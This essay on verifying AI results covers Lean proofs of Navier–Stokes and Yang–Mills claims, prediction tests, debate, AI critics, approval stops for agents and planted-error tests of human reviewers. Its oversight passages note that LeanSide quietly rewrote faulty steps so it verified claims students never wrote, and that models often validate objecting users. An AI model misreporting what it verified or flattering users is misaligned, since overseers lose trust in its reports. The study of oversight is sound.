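Some researchers think that explaining AI systems to their users is largely the wrong goal. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue that experts should instead test systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the ones that perform well. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on consistent results even if nobody understands how the system works. As a precedent from medicine, Lack and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex London's argument that doctors can reasonably prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, as long as good trials show that it is effective.

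Afroogh and colleagues also see a paradox in explanations that use a simpler model to describe a complex one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a mystery and would need no explanation. Otherwise, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful.

An incomplete explanation can still be useful, so the paradox is less damaging than it sounds. The self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested were far from perfect, but they improved predictions for every model. The case for verification is much stronger. For example, a machine-checked proof can establish a theorem even if nobody understands how the AI system found it.

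But certification, like any track record, needs results that somebody can check. Researchers running a drug trial can count how many patients recover, but the labour agency has no such result for its programme. Even if an agent had been right in 95 percent of test evaluations, the official could not learn from its certificate that this report leaves out 400 people.

Explanations can help a reviewer decide what to verify. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case reported by Šekrst and Geld, descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the questions but not the answers. The researchers could inspect those examples directly, so it no longer mattered much whether the descriptions were faithful.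 Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for this kind of debugging.

The official can use the agent's explanation in the same way. If it mentions the leavers, the official knows what to test. But an explanation also draws attention away from whatever it omits, so some checks, such as counting the people at each stage, should not start from it. If the agent says only that its model "suits the data", the official has nothing to check and should treat the choice of model as unexplained.

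## Accepting results whose derivation nobody can follow

People can sometimes confirm that a result is right without knowing how anyone reached it. If an AI system reports that 1,022,117 equals 1,009 times 1,013, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, however the system found them. Few results are this easy to check. The labour agency's official can't check the estimate of what training added to people's pay this way, because nobody can observe what the trainees would have earned without it. Anyone who relies on such a result without being able to follow the work needs some other reason to accept it, and some reasons are much stronger than others.

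### What a proof checker verifies

The strongest reason to accept a result whose derivation nobody can follow is a machine-checked proof. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step, including any that no person understands, follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Writing such proofs used to take so much work that mathematicians needed a special reason to do it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that Tom Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself of one of his own results. AI has removed much of the labour. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) points out that OpenAI released a Lean proof about fluid flow at the same time as the readable version.

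The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose somebody defines a "perfect programme" as a training programme with at least two trainees, each of whom earns more than all the others. No such programme can exist, so Lean would accept a valid proof that every perfect programme doubles its trainees' pay, but the theorem wouldn't apply to any real programme.

People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and check that they mean what the author intended. They also have to check the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and it flags any use of "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean provisionally accept an unfinished proof. Judging the definitions takes knowledge of the subject, but usually far less time than following the proof.

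### One assumption, two theorems

Two results about the Navier–Stokes equations show how much a reader can learn from the statement alone. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any external force, such as gravity. A separate condition is that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup.

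The official description of the prize problem, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, f is zero and the motion always stays smooth. In C and D, the motion breaks down for some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force. (Within each pair, one statement is about a fluid that fills all of space and the other about a pattern that repeats.)

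In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem, which allow an outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove blowup with no outside force (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

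The November theorem answers a question that the September theorem left open, whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. The September proof can't be adapted by simply deleting the force, because its fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest if nothing pushed it. A newspaper reader could easily take these for two proofs of the same thing, but anyone who looks up what the force f is in each theorem can see the difference without reading either proof.

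Reading the statement can also settle a doubt, such as whether the force in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof keeps it from meeting the prize's formal criteria. Statements C and D explicitly allow a smooth force, so the force is no obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the force as the main issue, and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how the company rates its result against those criteria.

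Lean verifies only the proof written in Lean. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem stands either way, but a mathematician who finds a gap in the paper has learned nothing about the verified proof, and one who builds on a step in the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

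### Accepting a proof and understanding it

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another prize problem asks for proof that the theory is mathematically well defined, or "exists", and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. An OpenAI model proved that the theory exists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result in November. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

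Accepting a proof on these terms is reasonable. The kernel had already checked the steps more thoroughly than five people could, but it could not detect a mistake in the statement being proved, so the physicists focused on checking the statement.

The main dispute about the result is also over the statement. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes properties such as the mass gap. Roughly, a proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit but establishes little about that limit. Woit thinks OpenAI's model proved only this, while the committee judged that it had solved the existence half of the problem. Neither side alleges a faulty step, so to settle the matter specialists have to compare the properties in the formal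 theorem with those the problem requires.

Definitions can matter even more when an author supplies their own. *New Member* (Washburn, July 2025) presented a Lean proof of both existence and the mass gap, with no added axioms and no unfinished steps. It derived everything from four constants in Washburn's own framework, Recognition Science. The final theorem was that something exists that satisfies a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym". The name doesn't establish that the condition describes the theory physicists use, so a reader has to check the definition. More than a year later, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, still thought a proof of the mass gap was probably far off.

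Experts who work through a proof that Lean has already certified become only slightly more certain that the theorem is true. But if they understand the proof, they can explain why the theorem is true and try the same ideas on other problems.

Tao ranks three November results by how "digested" they are. The proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, is readable and formalised. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof has a broadly clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which an internal AI model generated, is enormous and exists only in Lean. All three have been written for the same checker, so the ranking does not reflect how certain they are.

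### Does understanding matter if the result is right?

Many mathematicians think the point of their work is understanding. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could do it without new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that if AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems will keep rising even though understanding has stopped growing.

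In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding and value problems as a way to get it, to those who want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers puts himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong.

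In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues for using results before anyone understands them. He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. A formally verified theorem from an AI system is at least as safe to build on. Nguyen also expects that having too many proofs to study will force mathematicians to decide which are worth understanding.

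The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nguyen is right that someone can responsibly use a verified theorem without understanding its proof, provided they know what it assumes. The medallists have the better argument about what happens next. Someone who knows only that a fluid can blow up under a smooth force can't say whether the force was essential or just convenient, and so has little idea which theorem to try for next. If only AI systems know that, people can still accept or reject each result but will find it harder to choose the direction of research. (Who deserves credit for such proofs is a separate dispute.)

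### Linking ordinary reasoning to a checker

Few people can write Lean, so most can't have their own arguments checked this way. LeanSide, a system released in October 2026, lets people write a proof in ordinary language and translates it into Lean. Guo, Kothari and colleagues built it for a university course in linear algebra (*LeanSide*, 2026).

A language model first splits the student's text into the smallest steps that make sense by themselves, and works out what vague words refer to. Another part of the system turns each claim into a Lean statement, and a third tries to prove it. The system then translates the Lean statements back into English and shows the translations beside the student's own steps. The model translating back into English has no access to the student's text, so it can't hide a mistranslation by copying the student's wording. Before submitting, the student confirms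 that each translated step is what they meant.

Twenty-three students wrote 137 proofs in the study sessions. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't express such a claim, so the system kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it. This corrected the student's mistake, so the system verified a statement the student had not written.

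The students were fairly good at noticing this, though none of them knew enough Lean to write a proof alone. They agreed with the experts on whether a translation was faithful for 87 percent of the faithful steps and 83 percent of the unfaithful ones. The system was much less helpful when it rejected a step, because only 61 of 97 error messages accurately explained what was wrong. It also reported errors in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs, often because its prover couldn't handle an unusual approach.

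In one case the verification software translated an incorrect step faithfully but still passed it. The software had classified the step as a restatement of something already known, and it doesn't verify restatements. An unsupported assumption can therefore get past a proof checker if the software around the checker treats the assumption as given.

The same approach could help outside mathematics wherever a conclusion follows from fixed rules. For example, the labour agency could use it to check whether an applicant meets the legal conditions for a place on the course. The agency couldn't use it to show that the people who left resemble those who stayed, because no rule of logic settles that.

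### Testing what a result predicts

Most knowledge has no formal proof. Douglas (2026) observes in *Axioms for physical reasoning* that most results in theoretical physics rest on arguments that physicists trust without a rigorous proof, and that for many results no proof is within reach. Physicists relied on Yang–Mills theory for decades without a proof that it exists, because its predictions matched experiments extremely closely.

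A prediction is a good test of a result if the prediction would probably fail were the result wrong. Suppose an AI agent's model, which nobody at the agency can follow, implies that the course adds $800 to pay in the second year. The agency has more applicants than places next year, so it draws lots and later compares the second-year pay of the winners and losers. The difference has a standard error of $250, meaning that chance alone would typically shift it by about that much. If the winners earn $700 more, that outcome is nearly 47 times as probable if the true effect is $800 as if the course does nothing. The agency's officials now have good reason to believe that the course raises pay by roughly the amount the agent claimed.

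A prediction that trainees' pay will rise next year would be nearly worthless by comparison. Pay usually rises for everyone, so the prediction would probably come true even if the course were useless. The agent should also make its predictions before the results exist, since someone can adjust a model to fit almost any known outcome.

A successful test supports the tested claim and perhaps closely related ones, but not the rest of the model. The lottery could confirm the average effect even if the agent were completely wrong about which trainees benefit most. Tests also take time, and the head of the agency may have to decide about the programme before anyone's second-year pay is known.

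### Independent replication

The agency can have someone else redo the analysis from the original files and question, without seeing the first agent's code, report or answer. Collecting new data is better still, because the same flawed survey can mislead two careful analysts.

Cui and Alexander also recommend using models from at least two providers, and one of their results shows why. When they split a task into five prompts, Gemini Flash 3 failed every time because it mishandled a file path at the second step. This error was obvious because the program stopped. If the model had instead dropped the 400 leavers every time, the runs would have produced matching estimates and no warning, and an analyst who took agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would have been misled.

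Disagreement between replications is often more useful than agreement. If one agent finds a gain of $1,000 and another a loss of $600, the official can compare how many people are in each dataset and quickly find the leavers. If the two agents agree, the official learns something only if the second could plausibly have reached a different answer.

### A track record on similar cases

When nobody can test a result directly, people may accept it because the process that produced it has usually been right. Ferrario and colleagues base this idea on computational reliabilism, the theory that a computational process's reliability can justify believing its output. They attribute reliability to the whole process, including the task, the AI system and the rules for consulting it, rather than to any single answer. An AI system's record from when experienced evaluators checked its work therefore doesn't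 carry over to when a busy official uses the same system.

The record also has to come from similar cases. Suppose an agent has evaluated 200 training programmes for which experiments later revealed the true effect, and its estimate was close enough in 190 of them, or 95 percent. Nearly everybody finished the course in 190 of the 200 programmes, and the agent got 188 of those right. Many people left early in the other ten, and it got only two of those right. The agency's programme lost 400 of its 1,000 trainees, so the relevant success rate is 20 percent, and that figure is based on only ten cases.

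Narrowing the comparison makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer cases to learn from. The official can choose the features that matter, such as the share of leavers, before looking at the agent's results. Otherwise, the official could easily find some group of cases in which the agent looks excellent.

Old experiments are a convenient source of right answers for testing an agent, but a famous one may be in the model's training data. An agent that gives the correct effect of the National Supported Work programme might be repeating the published result instead of estimating it. Unpublished experiments make a fairer test. An update to the model can also change how it works, so the agency should repeat at least some of the old cases before relying on an earlier version's record.

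### AI critics and debate

A person who can't find the flaws in a piece of work may still recognise one when somebody points it out. The official might never think to look for missing trainees, but if a second AI system reports that the code removes 400 people in line 212, the official can check that line. An AI system used in this way is called a critic.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human contractors 63 percent of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false problems, which is a fairly good argument for letting a person make the final judgement on each criticism.

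A critic could be wrong or misleading, so some researchers have two AI systems argue for opposing answers and respond to each other in front of a judge who knows less than either. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, because an honest debater can keep questioning its weakest point until even an inexpert judge sees the problem.

Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. Most used questions about a long story that only the debaters could read in full.

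| Experiment | Who argued | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | People, with one argument for each answer | The arguments did not help judges answer |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People, over several rounds | Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent after hearing one expert who argued for a wrong answer half the time |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | AI models | Judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the story or a debate |

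The 2023 success is more informative than the 2024 one. Judges in the 2024 baseline had almost no information, so nearly any help would have improved their answers. In the 2023 study, Michael and colleagues compared debate with advice from a single expert who might be misleading the judges, which is closer to the official's situation with one agent. Adding an opposing expert raised the judges' accuracy by ten percentage points.

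These judges lacked information more than skill. A debater could quote a sentence from the story, and the judge could understand it immediately. The official could use a quoted line of code in much the same way, but a debate about standard errors might depend on a point that the official couldn't understand from any quotation. Each question also had one right answer. A debate could usefully show the official the case for each of two defensible methods, which the analysts in Anthropic's farm trial mostly missed, but the winner might just be the better debater. Debaters also have no reason to mention a mistake they both make.

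### Why a second copy is a weak check

Replications, critics and debates all help only to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of the errors in a report. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. More generally, if each misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

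m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Out of 100 errors, 12 get past both checkers instead of 4. The second checker misses 20 percent of all errors but 60 percent of those the first one missed. With a correlation of 1, the second checker catches none of the 20 errors the first one missed.

A second copy of the same model is likely to be closer to that end of the scale than a different checker would be. The two copies have the same training, so they tend to have the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits when a request is unclear. If a heading in the enrolment file leads one copy to drop the leavers, it will probably make that choice look normal to the other. Showing the second copy the first one's report makes this problem worse, because the second copy may then follow the same reasoning. A fresh copy can still catch a random slip, such as a misread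 figure, since it is unlikely to make the same one.

Changing providers helps, but less than the official might hope. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on several datasets. On one, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

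The official can often gain more by using a different kind of check. For example, a person or a few lines of ordinary code can compare the number of people at each stage of the analysis. This would catch far fewer kinds of error than a strong AI model would. But if the simple check misses half of all errors, the model misses 20 percent, and their misses are independent, then together they miss only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent. Two checkers that each miss 20 percent, with misses correlated at 0.5, would together miss 12 percent.

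## Setting up human review and testing whether it works

Like other checkers, the labour agency's official will miss some of the errors in a report. The number missed depends partly on how the agency arranges the review, including whether the official forms a view before or after reading the agent's.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One safeguard is to have the official write down an answer first. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

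*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, reports a randomised trial that tested it. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited its advice to be right for 90 percent of the first ten sounds, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

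Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half classified each sound unaided, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs.

Average accuracy fell from about 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The physicians did worse than the AI alone when it worked well, and when it worked badly they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

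Deciding first did not help. In the last block, the physicians who had decided first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap is about one heart sound in ten, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The two groups did differ significantly in how their accuracy changed over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but it is safer to conclude that deciding first didn't help than that it did harm.

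The physicians who decided first were about as accurate in their unaided answers at the end as at the beginning, but they grew less confident in those answers and then gave up some of the correct ones. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer turned a right answer into a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

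*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) concludes that review is no safeguard if the reviewer can't see the error. That fits the last block well but is a little too strong for the two before it, in which physicians caught enough errors to do better than the system they were checking.

### Why forcing has worked elsewhere

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

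People in the three forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw suggestions and explanations at once, though they still followed some. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that introduces a forcing step should expect complaints and can't judge the step by whether its staff like it.

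The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Somebody looking at a photograph of a meal can often see that the AI has misidentified an ingredient, and can also check its explanation. The physicians received only the word "normal" or "abnormal". Deciding first may give people a reason to examine an explanation that conflicts with their own answer, but this helps little when the AI gives no explanation.

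The physicians also had a good reason to switch. Suppose a physician is right 75 percent of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the physician should expect the AI to be right in eight out of nine disagreements (0.24 out of 0.27). Writing down an answer first doesn't change that calculation, so the physician also has to notice that the AI is no longer right 96 percent of the time.

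The rate of disagreement could have revealed this. The same physician would disagree with the AI on about three sounds in ten when it was 90 percent reliable, and on seven or eight in ten when it was always wrong. The group that decided first produced the record needed to spot this increase, but nobody showed them a running count. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once.

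The official should still decide first, mainly because this leaves a record. The agency's software can compare the official's answers with the agent's across many reports and warn someone if the two start to disagree more often. The agency could also require the official to write down a reason, based on the data, before switching to the agent's answer. Nobody has shown that this step works, so the agency would need to test it.

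The official can also do more of the work before involving the agent, for example by drafting the analysis plan and then asking the agent to criticise it. This takes longer, but it prevents the agent's preferences from determining the first draft. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, describes a similar arrangement at a clinic in Nairobi, where clinicians write their notes and an AI tool checks them.

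### Hearing the case for each option

In Anthropic's farm trial, analysts who heard a firm case for one option agreed with the agent on 86 percent of the choices. The labour agency could instead require its agent to write the strongest case for each defensible option, without recommending one. For example, the official could read one argument for comparing trainees with people who never enrolled, and another for comparing them with people who applied too late.

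The debate experiments are indirect evidence that this helps, because they used questions with one right answer, and their results were mixed. When both options are defensible, the agency should judge the arrangement by whether the official's choice still depends on which option the agent favours.

Hearing several sides is a poor way to settle facts. If the pay file gives an average of $21,000, a persuasive case for $23,000 can only mislead the official. Hearing several sides also gives the official more to read, so the agency should reserve it for a few choices that could change the conclusion.

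An agent that is biased towards one option may write a weak case for the other, so it is better to run a separate session for each option and tell the agent which one to defend. The software should also randomise the order in which the official reads the arguments, in case the first has an advantage. The official should then record what would have to be true for the rejected option to be the better one. An official who can't do this after reading a good case for that option probably hasn't considered it seriously.

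### Decisions that stop the work

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's view that requiring approval for every action an agent takes creates friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it sells agents, but arithmetic supports it. If the official has 30 minutes to approve 200 actions, each gets nine seconds, compared with five minutes each if only six decisions need approval.

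At a large scale, people can't approve every action. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic screened more than a billion of their decisions that month before the agents could act on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. Reviewing every decision for one second each would have taken about 1,700 people the whole month. Reviewing only the roughly 21,000 blocked actions, for a minute each, would have taken just over two people. The block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions passed the screen, so somebody also needs to examine a random sample of the allowed actions.

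For the labour agency, a decision should stop the work if it could change the conclusion and the agent can't settle it from the data, or if it would be hard to undo. The official might choose four such points:

- The agent has read the request but not yet looked at anyone's earnings after the course. The head of the agency confirms which effect to estimate and in which year.
- A step removes more than 5 percent of the people in the data.
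- The data fail a condition in the plan, such as similar pay in both groups before the course.
- The report is ready to leave the agency.

The second rule would have stopped the agent as soon as the number of trainees fell from 1,000 to 600. It works even if the agent doesn't treat dropping the leavers as unusual, as long as the software around the agent counts the trainees and enforces the stop. Agents seldom ask for clarification unprompted, so the agency shouldn't rely on the agent to decide when to ask.

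At each stop, the official needs to see the decision, the options and how much each option could change the estimate. A rough range is enough if the agent has not yet produced any estimates. An official who is shown only a long log and a "continue" button has the formal right to refuse but very little information for deciding whether to do so.

### How much one person can review

Agents can quickly produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents wrote. A full review would take much longer, because it also involves work such as tracing claims and rerunning analyses.

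By August, the agents that Anthropic employees directed ran for six hours for every hour of human work. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week, and added up the running time of agents and their sub-agents, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents did six times as much useful work. Anthropic also builds the agents it uses, so its staff are hardly typical.

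Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, the share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. These tracking tools help people find the work that needs attention. But if an AI system writes the summaries they display, the reviewer sees only what that system selected.

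The employees did not have more free time for reading, either. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

Agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for people. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It hardly matters at the labour agency, where an agent that waits overnight for an answer costs almost nothing. A manager who sees the waiting as waste could be tempted to demand quicker approvals, but a hurried approval could help to close a useful programme.

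The agency should therefore plan reviews around the time the reviewer has. Suppose a full review takes four hours and the official has 20 hours a week for reviewing, which is enough for five reports. If the agents produce 20 reports, the official could spend an hour on each, but that is only enough time to trace six important claims, without checking assumptions or methods. Reviewing five reports in full would be better. The official could choose three for the importance of what depends on them and two at random from the rest, to learn how good the others are likely to be. The agency should label the remaining 15 as unreviewed and not base decisions on them.

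### Objecting to the agent

Suppose the official reads that training raised earnings by $1,000 and tells the agent that this can't be right. The official may take a changed answer as confirmation of the error, or feel reassured if the answer stays the same. Whether either reaction is justified depends on how the agent generally responds to objections.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied this with 14 models and 2,310 short conversations. In each, a model answered a question, a simulated user objected, and the model replied. The researchers used six kinds of objection:

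| What the user disputes | Example |
|---|---|
| The fact itself | The claim is completely false |
| The evidence | The claim is baseless |
| The model's competence | Its reasoning is flawed |
| Agreement with established knowledge | It contradicts standard interpretations |
| The model's right to advise | It isn't qualified to advise on this |
| Responsibility for harm | The advice could cause real harm |

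The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent, dropped it in 15 percent and replaced it with another in 1.5 percent. They were much more agreeable in tone, validating the user in 85 percent of replies and openly pushing back in 2 percent. A third of replies contained an apology, but the model kept its claim in 59 percent of those. The official therefore needs to check whether the number or the code has changed, even if the agent says it made a mistake.

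Models differed greatly. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. More capable models were not consistently firmer. Most of the models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. Still, an agency can't assume that two products will respond to an objection in the same way.

The kind of objection also mattered. Models kept their advice 9 percentage points more often than average when the user attacked its evidence, and 7 points less often when the user disputed the model's right to give it. Neither objection contained new information about whether the advice was good. In health advice, models also referred the user to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57 percent of replies. A referral may be sensible, but it leaves the original claim unresolved.

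About 96 percent of the models' initial answers to factual questions were correct, so the models were usually right to keep those claims. The researchers raised the same objections whether or not an answer was right, so the study can't show whether the models would have responded differently to a well-founded objection.

That difference determines how much the official can learn by objecting. Suppose the agent gives way to a share y₁ of objections when its claim is wrong and a share y₀ when it is right. If it gives way, then

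odds that the claim is wrong = previous odds × y₁ / y₀.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a claim is wrong, and the agent gives way to 80 percent of objections to wrong claims and 20 percent of objections to right ones. If the official objects and the agent gives way, the official's estimate should rise to 50 percent. If the agent holds firm, it should fall to about 6 percent. If the agent always gives way or never does, the official learns nothing from its response, and the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

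The agency can estimate both shares by objecting, in the same words, to claims it knows are right and claims it knows are wrong. In real work, the official should object with evidence and avoid revealing which answer they want. For example, the official could point out that 1,000 people enrolled but only 600 appear in the comparison, and ask for the estimate with and without the other 400. The answer is useful even if the agent tends to agree with everybody.

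The agency also has to decide who can close an objection. If the agent can close one by replying, a confident answer may be enough to close it. A named person should do this instead, after recording what changed or why nothing needed to change.

### Planting known errors

The agency can find out how many errors its official misses by planting some and counting how many the official fails to catch. It can't tell from ordinary work, because nobody has a list of the errors in it.

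Researchers have used this method to measure overreliance. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Experience helped considerably in this task but made no detectable difference in the heart-sounds trial, though only 11 of the physicians in that trial were past their training.

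To run its own test, the agency could pick 100 items from past reports that two people have already checked thoroughly. An outside evaluator then introduces errors into 20 of them. Some errors should affect information, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim, and others should affect assumptions or methods, such as a line of code that drops some of the trainees. The official knows that tests take place, but not which reports contain errors. The evaluator keeps a sealed list of the errors and makes sure that no altered report leaves the agency.

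It also helps to give some reviewers the same reports without the errors, to separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the cases. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes this design in the trial of physicians who had taken a course on AI. Half received suggestions with errors in three of six cases, and the other half received suggestions without errors. The physicians given the errors chose the right leading diagnosis 18 percentage points less often.

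Suppose the labour agency's official catches 12 of the 20 planted errors, or 60 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the official's true catch rate runs from about 36 to 81 percent, so the official might miss anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two thirds of such errors. An official with a true rate of 36 percent would have only a 2.5 percent chance of catching 12 or more, and one with a true rate of 81 percent would have the same chance of catching 12 or fewer. With 100 planted errors and 60 caught, the interval would narrow to about 50 to 70 percent.

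The average can also hide the weakness that matters most:

| Type of planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 8 | 7 |
| Assumptions | 6 | 2 |
| Methods | 6 | 3 |

Six errors are too few to measure a catch rate, but two out of six is a good reason to plant more errors in assumptions next time.

The agency must also count false alarms, because an official who rejected all 100 items would catch every error. Suppose the official also flags four of the 80 sound items, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent with an interval of roughly 1 to 12 percent. If each false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one, then under the condition for useful overrides, this official would have to correct more than three quarters of the errors caught to improve on an agent that is right 90 percent of the time.

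Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do at least as well as the person alone. The agency should choose its standard before the test, and the test should include some items that the official assesses without the AI. In the first block of the heart-sounds trial, the physicians did not meet the first standard even though the AI was working well.

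Evaluators can only plant kinds of error that somebody has thought of, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A reviewer who meets an error in every fifth item will probably look harder than one who sees an error once a month, so the agency should spread later tests over a longer period. It could also make the agent's work gradually worse over several weeks of test reports, as in the heart-sounds trial, to see who notices. When it asks reviewers how the agent has been performing, it should start with an open question, because asking directly about a decline gives them a hint.

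### Testing influence and understanding

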